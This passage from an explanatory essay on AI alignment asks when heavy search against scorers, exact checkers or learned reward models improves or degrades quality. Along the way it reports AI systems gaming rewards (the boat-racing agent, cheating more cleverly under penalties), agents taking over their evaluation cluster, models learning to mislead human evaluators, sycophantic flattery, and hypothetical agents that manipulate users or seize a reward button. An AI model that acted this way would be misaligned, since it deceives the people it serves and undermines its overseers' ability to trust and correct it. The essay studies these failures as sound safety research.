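| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
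| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 |

With ρ = 0.5, the inexact scorer gets half the exact scorer's gain at every budget, and the gain never shrinks as the budget grows. For large n, the gain grows roughly like ρ√(2 ln n), so more search keeps helping as long as the correlation is positive. But the search is less efficient, and at ρ = 0.5 the user needs a little under 600 candidates to match what an exact scorer gets from 10.

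Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a slightly different argument. If the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then each extra point of proxy score adds a fixed fraction of a point of gold score. That fraction is the variance of the gold score divided by the sum of the gold and noise variances, so it is one half when the two are equal. Under these assumptions the gold score could only rise, but it fell in their experiments, so something other than this kind of noise must have caused the drop.

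Their explanation is that optimization pushes answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and selection will then favor answers so long that the extra length makes them worse. The proxy's error is no longer independent of quality, because the extra length that raises the score also lowers the quality.

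### Errors that cancel the gain

Even independent errors can undo the benefits of search if a few of them are large enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when this happens. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

They write the score as true quality plus an error and ask for the average quality of answers that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold represents searching harder. The result depends on the tails of the quality and error distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. If quality has no upper limit and the error is independent of it with a sufficiently light tail, average quality grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail, much heavier than quality's, average quality falls back to that of an answer picked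 at random.

A numerical example shows how few errors it takes. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer reports it exactly for 999 of every 1,000 answers. On the remaining answer, which is equally likely to be good or bad, the scorer adds an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1.

| Score threshold | Average quality above it, exact scorer | Average quality above it, scorer with rare errors |
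|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 0.1 |

At a threshold of 2, the errors hardly matter, because good answers are much more common than large errors. But only one answer in about 3.5 million has a true quality above 5, while one in 25,000 has an error that large. A score above 5 therefore nearly always belongs to an ordinary answer that the scorer has overrated. Testing the scorer on a few hundred random answers would probably not reveal this problem.

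Developers often try to prevent overoptimization by penalizing KL divergence during training, which keeps the model close to where it started. Kwa and colleagues prove that this does not guarantee protection when the score has a heavy tail. A model can make its average score arbitrarily high by very rarely giving a vastly overrated answer and otherwise behaving as before, so its outputs as a whole barely change. Capping the reward prevents this, although the cap may itself misstate what the designers want.

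But heavy tails probably do not explain the curves Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on random text, chatbot answers and strings found by searching for unusually high scores. Most results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They think it more likely that the errors in real reward models depend on quality, as in the example of answer length.

That possibility is troubling because errors can depend on quality and still look harmless on average. Kwa and colleagues describe a scorer that makes errors only on middling answers, with errors that average zero at every level of quality. Its highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers that happened to get a large positive error, even though many would call the scorer unbiased. Searching harder can never raise the quality above the top of the middling range.

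### Selecting pessimistically

Whether more search does harm depends on the selection rule as well as the scorer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n gets worse beyond some number of samples when the reward model is imperfect, and they give another rule that avoids this decline.

Best-of-n is vulnerable to rare scoring errors because drawing more samples makes it more likely to find them. Suppose a reward model scores answers from 0 to 1 and makes only one mistake. It gives a 1 to a worthless answer that should get a 0, and the language model writes that answer once in 10,000 attempts. The reward model's mean squared error is then 0.0001, which looks excellent. But the bad answer has about a 1% chance of appearing among 100 samples, a 63% chance among 10,000 and a more than 99% chance among 50,000. If no other answer gets a 1, best-of-n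 selects the bad answer whenever it appears.

A short calculation shows what would limit the damage. For each answer, let w be the number of times more often the selection rule returns it than the original model would. The average amount by which the scorer overrates the returned answers equals the average of w × error over the original model's answers. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), this is at most

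√(average of w²) × √(average of error²).

The first factor describes the selection rule and grows as the rule concentrates on answers that the original model seldom gives. The second describes the reward model and is 0.01 in the example. If the first factor is 5, the reward model can overrate the returned answers by at most 0.05 on average, no matter which answers it misjudges. Under best-of-n, w can be as large as n for a rare answer with a high score, so the guarantee weakens with every extra sample.

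Huang and colleagues' algorithm builds this limit into how it chooses answers. It maximises the expected score minus a penalty that grows with the average of w². The best compromise gives no weight to answers that score below a cut-off and weights the rest in proportion to how far they exceed it. Since scores have a maximum, the weights do too. Extra samples then bring the system closer to a fixed target instead of pushing it towards ever rarer answers. They call the approach pessimistic because it discounts high scores on unusual answers.

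They tested it on the same kind of school mathematics problems with an open reward model. As the number of samples grew, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while that of the pessimistic rule rose and then stopped improving. Someone also has to choose the strength of the rule's penalty, which gives up gains if it is too strong and lets too many errors through if it is too weak. They also prove that for any selection rule, there are cases in which the reward model's errors and the rarity of good answers keep it well short of the best result. An exact checker has no such limit, and extra search can still find a proof that all the earlier attempts missed.

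### A small test with a known truth

Most experiments on reward models have no exact measure of quality, which makes it hard to compare the two kinds of scorer directly. Reddy M and Karmakar compared them in a toy setting where they could compute quality exactly. Their paper is a preprint and uses the results to promote their own training method, so it deserves some caution, but they fixed many of their predictions in advance and reported the ones that failed.

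The task was to find a short program built from six arithmetic operations, such as adding one or squaring. A candidate's true quality was the share of eight test inputs on which its output matched a hidden program's. The exact checker ran the candidate and counted the matches. The learned scorer was a simple statistical model whose only inputs were the program's length, the operations it contained, and which pairs of operations were adjacent. With one candidate, the average quality was 0.08. Choosing among 2,048 candidates with the exact checker raised it to 0.83. With the learned scorer, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10, although the winning candidates' scores kept rising.

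They expected the same collapse in a richer language with about 10 billion possible programs, but it did not happen. A weak learned scorer levelled off, at 0.191 with 256 candidates and 0.184 with 4,096, a difference small enough to be chance. A stronger one kept improving over the whole range, from 0.06 to 0.36. The weak scorer also showed the limits of the bell-curve calculation. Its correlation with true quality was about 0.5, but with 4,096 candidates it achieved only about a third of the exact checker's result, because its errors had patterns that selection could exploit.

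Results were similar when language models acted as judges. Reddy M and Karmakar had Claude Haiku 4.5 write Python programs and then pick the best without running them. Its choices were 84% as good as the exact checker's with two candidates and 73% as good with 32. A stronger model from the same family fell from 86% to 82%, a drop that could be due to chance. Choosing among 32 programs puts little pressure on a judge, so the stronger model might still fail in a longer search or in training.

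Exact checks on a few of the scorer's own choices helped a good deal. In the small language, the researchers ran the 32 programs that the learned scorer rated highest in each round and retrained it on the results. After ten rounds, the quality of its top choice had risen from 0.15 to 0.31, while the quality for a scorer that was not retrained had fallen to 0.13. Checking 150 of the scorer's picks improved it more than checking 1,500 random programs, because errors in its picks do the most harm. This advantage did not carry over to real Python code, where the scorer was so weak that checking its picks provided little information.

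An exact checker that meets the four conditions is therefore sufficient for safe search, but not necessary. A scorer would also do if every score were within some small amount e of the true quality. The winner's quality is at least its score minus e. Its score is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate, whose score is at least its own quality minus e. So the winner is never more than 2e worse than the best candidate, however many candidates there are. An exact scorer is the case where e is zero. It is hard to ensure that every score is this accurate. Tests of a reward model usually report its average error on ordinary answers, and a low average doesn't rule out large errors on a few. The scorer with rare errors was exactly right on 99.9% of answers and still lost nearly all the benefit of search.

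## The argument that exact checkers show search can scale safely

If the scorer decides whether more search helps or harms, it is tempting to conclude that alignment comes down to building good scorers. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers have hugely increased the optimization pressure against exact checkers, and the true quality of the results has not fallen.
2. The systems that use exact checkers differ from those trained on human preferences chiefly in the scorer.
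3. So search as such is not what fails.
4. Developers can make scorers for other targets, including human values, accurate and robust enough to withstand the same pressure.
5. So alignment is largely a matter of building better scorers.

Step 3 is the weak lesson and step 5 is the strong one. Different researchers have defended different parts of this argument, and it would be unfair to attribute all of it to any one of them.

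### More pressure, same quality

The first premise is easiest to defend for games and formal proof. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, got its reward from the rules of the game, and long training made it much stronger than any human player. Proof search that uses Lean's kernel as the checker likewise keeps finding more valid proofs as it gets more compute.

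Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, offers an explanation. Many tasks are much easier to check than to do, as with a sudoku. Others are the reverse. Anyone can invent a diet in a minute, but it takes years to find out whether it is healthy. Wei's "verifier's law" is the claim that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. A task is verifiable in his sense to the extent that:

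- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- a check takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the result closely tracks quality
- the score ranks solutions by degree

One of Wei's examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller ones of a fixed size, the kind of problem AlphaEvolve works on. On such tasks a model can take many training steps and learn a lot from each. Wei adds that people can often make a task easier to verify by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key or a broad set of tests.

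Verifier's law concerns capability, or how quickly AI gets better at raising a score, and doesn't address whether the score is worth raising. For example, a company can measure exactly how long people spend in its app and train a model to increase that time, whether or not they are glad of it afterwards. Heavy search can also find bad answers that score well, even when the score closely tracks quality on nearly all answers. Wei's evidence for the law is that most proposed benchmarks were easy to verify and AI has solved them so far. But he also notes that benchmarks that are hard to verify would struggle to become popular, which weakens his evidence because it leaves few of them for comparison.

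The premise therefore holds only where the checker meets the four conditions for safe search, which the faulty checker used to train LongCat-Flash-Prover did not, and only if "quality" means the narrow thing that the checker tests, such as a valid proof or a won game. Even then, a program can do very well on average and still have weak spots. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, noted in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that Go programs that outplay humans have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. The rules of Go give the right result for every game, but training against ordinary play need not prepare a program for an opponent who is looking for its mistakes. Such weaknesses matter for alignment, where one rare failure may count for more than a good average. They are not a case of overoptimization, though, because more training did not make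 these programs worse.

### The scorer or the setting

The second premise has a confounding problem, because the good record of exact checkers could owe as much to the sealed settings they were used in as to the checkers themselves. In the comments on Steven Byrnes's essay *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), a reader points out that AlphaZero and similar programs succeeded in environments that were easy to make unhackable. A chess program can only move pieces, and can't change the rules or threaten the referee, whereas an AI assistant may act on real computers and among real people.

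Some experiments have changed the scorer but kept the setting the same. In Reddy M and Karmakar's small programming language, heavy search worked well with the exact checker and badly with the learned scorer. Gao and colleagues' language model could only submit text to a fixed reward model, a setting about as closed as chess, and quality still fell. So quality can fall even when the setting isn't open.

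But an open setting adds a way to fail that an exact scorer doesn't prevent. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, describe an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster that ran their evaluation. Even an exact answer key can't show whether an agent worked out an answer or broke into a system to get it. The claim that the systems differ mainly in the scorer is therefore fair for the controlled experiments but doubtful for agents with network access.

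Despite this objection, the conclusion that search itself is not what fails still holds, partly because it is so modest. One domain in which heavy search does no harm is enough to refute the idea that search always makes things worse eventually. It would still be misleading to attribute the decline only to the scorer, since Huang and colleagues avoided it by changing just the selection rule.

### Whether judging is easier than doing

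The strong lesson depends on whether people can build good enough scorers for values. In a 2022 essay, Leike gives a general reason to hope they can, which is that evaluation is easier than generation. Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. For one large class of problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but most experts believe it cannot always find one quickly. Leike thinks something similar holds for sports, consumer products, most jobs and academic research. For example, people can tell which of two phones is better without being able to build either.

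He also had evidence that models can be trained toward fuzzy goals. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from about 50,000 human comparisons. This increased people's preference for its answers about as much as making the model more than 100 times larger. The learned scorer succeeded here, though under moderate optimization pressure.

His example from research is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. By his estimate, a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5% of decisions. Against that baseline, the real committees were about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. They may also have agreed for bad reasons, such as a shared taste for fashionable topics.

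Leike himself lists exceptions to the rule that checking work is easier than producing it. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Code is harder to judge if the reviewer can't safely run it. Work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For instance, a malicious system could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know about that trick would miss it.

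The principle also compares effort, but search depends on how accurate the evaluation is. A reviewer who spends 12 hours on a paper and is wrong one time in five may be useful to a conference, but would be a very poor scorer for a system that submits a million papers and keeps the one with the best review. Leike himself expects any measure of alignment research to break under enough optimization, and hopes that some measures will be useful until people find better ones.

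Results since then have been mixed. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, now at Anthropic, reports a large improvement in the company's models between May and November 2025. His measure is an automated audit, in which one language model tries to get another to misbehave and a separate model judges the outcome. But his team made little progress on what he calls "hard fuzzy tasks", despite working on them for much of that year. His best guess is that reasoning does not help on the fuzzy tasks for which people have labels.

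One way round this is to make more of the work measurable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery, as measured by public benchmarks. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in automated audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Optimizing against imperfect scorers therefore produced improvements that carried over to other tests, which is some evidence that such scorers can be good enough. But people already understood these failures well enough to write benchmarks for them, and each training run lasted only about half an hour on one chip.

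In April 2026 Leike wrote in a post on X that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. So his team had set its automated researchers to work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge reliably. He said progress there would let them take on fuzzier problems. His account implies that good scorers for fuzzy research have yet to be built.

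Another objection, from a reader of Leike's January essay, is that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas closely related AI models are likely to make the same ones. Suppose ten judges each accept a certain bad answer 10% of the time. The chance that all ten accept it is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but 10% if they always err together. Developers can't tell which case they are in by counting how many judges agree.

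### Rewards from the world

David Silver, who led AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, propose a different source of scores. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they expect future agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions. The rewards would come from "grounded" signals, which are measurable quantities in the world, such as exam results, profit or energy use. For a user who wanted help getting fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.

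A neural network would choose the combination. In its simplest form, the reward would be

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

where each s is a measured signal and each w is the weight that the network gives it. The agent acts to raise r, while a slower process adjusts the weights to raise the user's reported satisfaction. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback could then guide a great deal of independent learning.

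Byrnes objects that the signals are not what the user cares about. An agent could raise the step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, or improve a Spanish exam result by bribing the examiner. Adjusting the weights doesn't help if every setting rewards some dangerous plan. The user's satisfaction is another signal, and a capable agent could raise it by threatening or manipulating the user. Even if a step counter records its own movements perfectly, a high count doesn't guarantee a fitter user, and nothing isolates the counter from the agent.

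The strength of this objection depends on what the agent can do. A fitness app that can only send reminders can't force anyone onto a treadmill, and some weighting of sleep and steps may serve its users well. But Silver and Sutton have in mind agents whose long-term plans people may not understand, and Byrnes's examples are a fair test for those agents. He thinks a good reward probably exists, but that nobody yet knows how to write it.

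The discussion below his essay centers on whether companies will have to solve the problem anyway. A reader argues that companies would have to fix their scorers to make progress, because bad scorers hold back capability too. For example, a model rewarded for research papers that look good but are wrong will not learn to do good research.

Byrnes answers with a thought experiment about a reward button. Someone tells an agent to earn a billion dollars and presses the button only when the money is in the bank and enough time has passed to be sure they won't regret it. They don't need to understand the agent's methods or define any other measure of success. Byrnes points out that the agent does all the work before the person judges the result, in response to the reader's objection that waiting for human verdicts gives up most of the value of automation.

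Byrnes thinks the button would not work for alignment research, because people can stay convinced by a wrong argument, and that it would stop working once the agent could seize it. The reader is more hopeful, since in many fields checking is much easier than solving. If Byrnes is right, companies could build very capable agents without developing good scorers for alignment, so commercial pressure can't be relied on to produce them.

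### Proofs about the world

The most direct way to extend exact checking beyond mathematics is to describe the relevant part of the world mathematically, as David Dalrymple and colleagues propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how doses change blood sugar, and the specification would set a minimum safe level. The proof would show that the chance of the pump taking a patient below that level is under some limit.

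The proof is only as trustworthy as the world model. Suppose the proof limits the chance of harm to ε as long as the model is right, and there is a chance δ that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The overall chance of harm is then at most ε + δ. If ε is one in a million and δ is 1%, this bound is about 1%, and a stronger proof would hardly lower it.

Engineers can reduce δ for an insulin pump by testing the model against many measurements. Nobody has a comparably good model of how a conversation changes what a person believes or wants. Dalrymple and colleagues also aim at safety, which is narrower than human values in general. We may be able to specify certain harms precisely enough to rule them out even if we can't specify helpfulness or honesty, so the approach could provide robust scorers for some targets but not others.

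### Patching against growing pressure

Most developers work less formally. When a model exploits a scorer, they fix the fault and train again. Byrnes expects this to keep working until agents can anticipate the correction and plan around it. A broader objection is that optimization pressure grows faster than people's ability to patch faults by hand. Agents that take on longer tasks with more tools have more ways to cheat, and stronger models explore more of them. Christiano and Wiblin report that models sometimes respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly, and that none of the proposed fixes is yet dependable.

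Counting loopholes overstates the problem somewhat, because one fix can close many of them. LongCat's stricter check blocked many related tricks because the developers knew exactly which parts of the file the model was allowed to change. Nobody can define the ways of misleading a user that precisely.

One proposed remedy is to train the scorer to catch the model's tricks while the model trains against it, and to give the scorer an archive of past tricks that the model can't access. The scorer would then improve along with the model. But only people can settle whether a borderline case counts as cheating, and they can label a limited number of cases, while the model can generate as many scored attempts as it needs.

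The same proposal would make honest work more attractive. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the model can use a trick that always passes. A random audit examines 1% of outputs, always detects the trick, and replaces its reward with a penalty of L. The trick then earns 0.99 − 0.01L on average. If honest work succeeds 20% of the time, it earns more than the trick only when L is above 79. If the task is impossible, perhaps because someone forgot to supply a file, honest work earns nothing and L has to be above 99.

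The proposal would therefore let the model appeal by submitting evidence that the task is impossible and an estimate of the appeal's chance of success. If a successful appeal earned 0.5, a penalty above 49 would be enough. The model would also earn a separate reward for confessing to tricks it used, and a more powerful judge would compare the confession with the scorer's findings. That judge can also be wrong, and if it shares a blind spot with the scorer and the model doesn't confess, the trick will still go unnoticed.

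### From a good scorer to a good system

Even a scorer that withstood heavy search would not show that alignment is mostly a matter of building better scorers. Training rewards what a model does during training, but its later behavior depends on what it has learned to pursue. Byrnes illustrates this gap, usually called goal misgeneralization, with the example of an addictive drug. The drug would be intensely rewarding, but many people avoid it because they have learned to want other things and don't want to become addicted. An AI agent that plans with a learned sense of what is good could also depart from its reward in situations that training didn't cover. If it copies itself to another computer, it may be too late to correct it.

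The strong lesson therefore also depends on good behavior continuing when no scorer is running. Theorem proving hardly tests this, because users can run Lean on every finished proof.

The argument supports only one of its two conclusions, the one about search, and only for checkers that meet the conditions for safe search. The success of exact checkers gives little reason to expect equally robust scorers for human values, because each exact checker began with a definition of success that someone could write down.

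## The argument that exact domains are a special case

Sceptics of the strong lesson can accept the claims about theorem proving and still deny that they tell us much about values. They argue that heavy search is safe in mathematics because mathematics meets conditions that values cannot. Of the four conditions for safe search, soundness and isolation look mainly like engineering problems, since developers can look for bugs in a checker and limit which files and networks an agent can reach. Coverage and independence depend on what is being tested. To meet them, a test of helpfulness would have to include everything people want from a helpful answer, and whether an answer is helpful could not depend on how the judge reacts to it.

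### What a specification leaves out

Economists have studied the coverage problem in contracts for decades. Ideally, an employer would write a contract that fixes the worker's pay for every action in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this ideal with a reward function, the rule that tells an AI agent how much each action is worth in each situation. They argue that complete reward functions are routinely impossible, just as complete contracts are. People can't foresee every circumstance, and working out terms for all the ones they do foresee costs too much. Some of what matters is also impossible to describe or verify. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

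An exact score can still leave out part of what developers want. OpenAI once rewarded an agent for the points it earned in a boat-racing game, and the agent learned to circle a group of targets without finishing the race. The game counted the points correctly, but the developers had wanted the agent to race.

People get by with incomplete contracts because they fill in what is missing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a mover whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room but doesn't cover a vase that later appears in her path. She walks round it because law, custom and her own conscience supply an implied term about breakages. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase. A general rule such as "disturb as little as possible" could not replace the mover's judgement. The vase hardly matters if the boxes hold equipment that injured patients need urgently,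 but it matters again if those patients believe it is sacred.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks that leaving out a single human value can ruin everything else. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he imagined an AI that had every human value except the desire for novelty and might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever. Whether a missing value does that much damage depends on what happens to that value while the AI optimizes the others.

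### Strong incentives on the measured part

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this question in 1991 with a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In their example, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a school may do better to pay a fixed salary.

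A small example in the spirit of their model shows the mechanism. A teacher puts effort t into test practice and c into creative work. Each unit of effort brings 3 units of satisfaction, and the school adds a bonus of b for each unit of test practice. Effort is also tiring, and work on one task makes the other more tiring. The teacher chooses t and c to maximize

(3 + b)t + 3c − ½t² − ½c² − ½tc,

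which gives t = 2 + 4b/3 and c = 2 − 2b/3, as long as the bonus is no more than 3. The pupils need both kinds of teaching, so suppose their benefit is t × c.

| Bonus | Test practice | Creative work | Benefit to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The small bonus helps because the teacher works harder overall. The largest one eliminates the benefit, even though the school measures test practice perfectly. The damage comes from the term ½tc, which makes the two tasks compete. Without it, the bonus would increase test practice without changing creative work.

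Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and an AI system optimizes a proxy that mentions only some of them. One of their examples is a system that chooses what to show users of a social network. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true objective is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which stands for users' limited attention. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose the feed starts out diverse and healthy but earns little:

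| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The last step adds about 0.1 to the proxy and takes about 1.9 off the true total. The loss stops there because the system gains nothing by pushing diversity or well-being below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers cases in which the loss can continue. It assumes that:

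- more of every attribute is better for people
- the attributes compete for limited resources
- the proxy omits at least one attribute and never changes, and the AI pushes it as high as it can go
- within those resources, no gain in some attributes can make up for an unlimited loss in another
- the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these assumptions, the AI eventually pushes true utility below any given level. Even in the state with the highest proxy score among those where true utility is at or above that level, the AI can raise the score further by shifting a little from the omitted attribute to a measured one. The highest possible score must therefore lie in a state where true utility is below that level.

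This result does not apply to theorem proving when the user wants only a valid proof, because the checker then omits nothing the user wants. A mathematician who also wants the proof to explain why the theorem is true has the same problem as the designers of the feed. The result is less convincing for chatbots because it assumes that the qualities a user wants compete for a fixed supply of effort. A model has no such fixed supply, and it can get better at algebra without becoming less honest.

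### What training on checkable tasks does to other behavior

Some experiments do find competition. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They told the models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know, and tested them on questions that had no answer, for example because a necessary number was missing. All four refused less often after training. One model's refusal rate on a set of word problems fell from 30% to 8%. The reward explains this, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0, while a guess might be right and earn 1.

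The remedy was another exact check. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for refusing them. The same model then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%, although all the added problems were mathematical. The remedy hardly worked on the smallest model until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training set, and it usually lowered accuracy on solvable problems by a few points. The test counted only the exact phrase, so a model that explained what was missing in other words got no credit. Still, once the developers had thought of the missing behavior, they could train much of it with an exact check.

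Training on checkable tasks largely preserves other behavior. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, gave harmful requests to models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. The average change was −0.02 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4. Two models that other developers had trained to imitate worked solutions got worse by 0.83 on average. Those models had learned from different data, however, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

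Cho and colleagues also derive a formula that helps explain why the results differ. If training maximizes success minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, the best solution multiplies the probability of each way of answering by e^(g/β) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here g is the chance that a given way of answering succeeds. Safety therefore changes only if safe ways of answering succeed more or less often than unsafe ones.

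A model might say "I don't know" to a hard problem 30% of the time and otherwise guess, with a 20% chance of being right. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the weight of guessing by e², or about 7.4, and leaves the weight of refusing unchanged, so the refusal rate drops to about 5%. Refusing to help with a crime has no such disadvantage, because it doesn't reduce success at mathematics. But the formula treats each request separately, and a real model may carry a habit from one kind of request to another.

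There is also an exception to the average. When Cho and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model, its rate of harmful replies on the largest test set rose from about 10% to 16%. Together, the two studies suggest that training on checkable tasks mainly damages behavior that competes with the score. This makes the theorem less alarming than it looks, but developers have to know which behavior competes, which Shi and colleagues learned by testing for it.

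### Judges who respond to persuasion

Unlike the validity of a proof, the rating of a piece of advice depends on the reader's reaction, so a system can raise the rating by giving better advice or by being more persuasive. Human workers face the same incentive. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention car mechanics who earned money for each completed repair and misled customers about which repairs they needed.

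*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this problem. The researchers trained models against stand-ins for human approval, then paid people to judge the answers. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a program. Training the models raised the share of programs that evaluators approved by 14.3 percentage points, but barely raised the share that were correct. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

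These results now look much less general. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software had cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in more than 85% of cases. The reward models did not see the stories. When Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the task with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even with the shortened stories. They did not repeat the human evaluations, so Wen and colleagues' finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands, although it came from a set-up in which the model had little chance of earning approval honestly.

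Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in real products. In a well-known failure of such training in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Results from automated tests and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The ratings may have correctly recorded what users liked in the moment, but that can differ from what served them.

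Recent models can also change people's minds on purpose. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for policy positions in text chats. Elite competitive debaters shifted agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations.

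The AI systems had instructions to persuade, so these experiments measure how well they can persuade, not what they do when someone asks for advice. They also persuaded mainly by supplying information, which may have left some people better informed. But researchers can't tell from a change of opinion whether the person learned something or was misled. The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length. Developers could perhaps protect human judges by limiting how much a system can write to them, though nobody has shown that this works when people judge an AI's own output.

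### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* that these problems could add up across society. AI makes it easier to achieve whatever people can measure, because a system can try many approaches and keep those that work. But it is much easier to persuade people than to help them find out what is true, and much easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. At first, improving the measure also advances the real goal, and when it stops doing so, people notice and change the measure. As AI takes over more of the work, however, people rely more on AI systems for information about how things are going, and their own reasoning may have less and less influence on the outcome. Christiano expected this to happen gradually, without any single disaster that would make everyone stop.

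The success of exact checkers makes the first part of this argument more plausible. If Wei's verifier's law is right, AI will improve fastest at tasks that are easy to check, and institutions will be tempted to give those tasks more weight, like the school with the large bonus. The later part is a forecast, and its accuracy depends on how well people adapt. Schools and police forces already know that others can game their statistics, and many use several measures along with human judgement.

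### A perfect predictor of approval

A thought experiment separates inaccuracy from the other problems with reward models. In it, a program predicts without error how highly a particular person would rate any answer after reading it. The program is fixed, and the system searching for answers can't tamper with it. It is as sound and isolated a checker of this person's approval as Lean's kernel is of proofs. If inexactness were the only problem with reward models, it would be safe to search as hard as possible for answers this program rates highly.

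The system would choose the answer that this person would rate highest out of everything it could write. That answer might be excellent advice, or it might be text tailored to the person's vanity, fears and gaps in knowledge. The predictor gives both the same score if the person would, and a longer search explores more ways of winning approval without deserving it. Predicting the person's ratings exactly is therefore not enough to ensure that the advice is good.

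Yudkowsky goes much further, claiming in his 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal that an AI that perfectly learned and maximized people's ratings would kill them. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue about that claim, one participant asks why an objective that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be catastrophic, when it might just lose some value in some places. The other replies that in many situations people's ratings are very different from what they want. For example, queues might take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of the memory of it. A system that maximized ratings given afterwards would give the queues too little weight.

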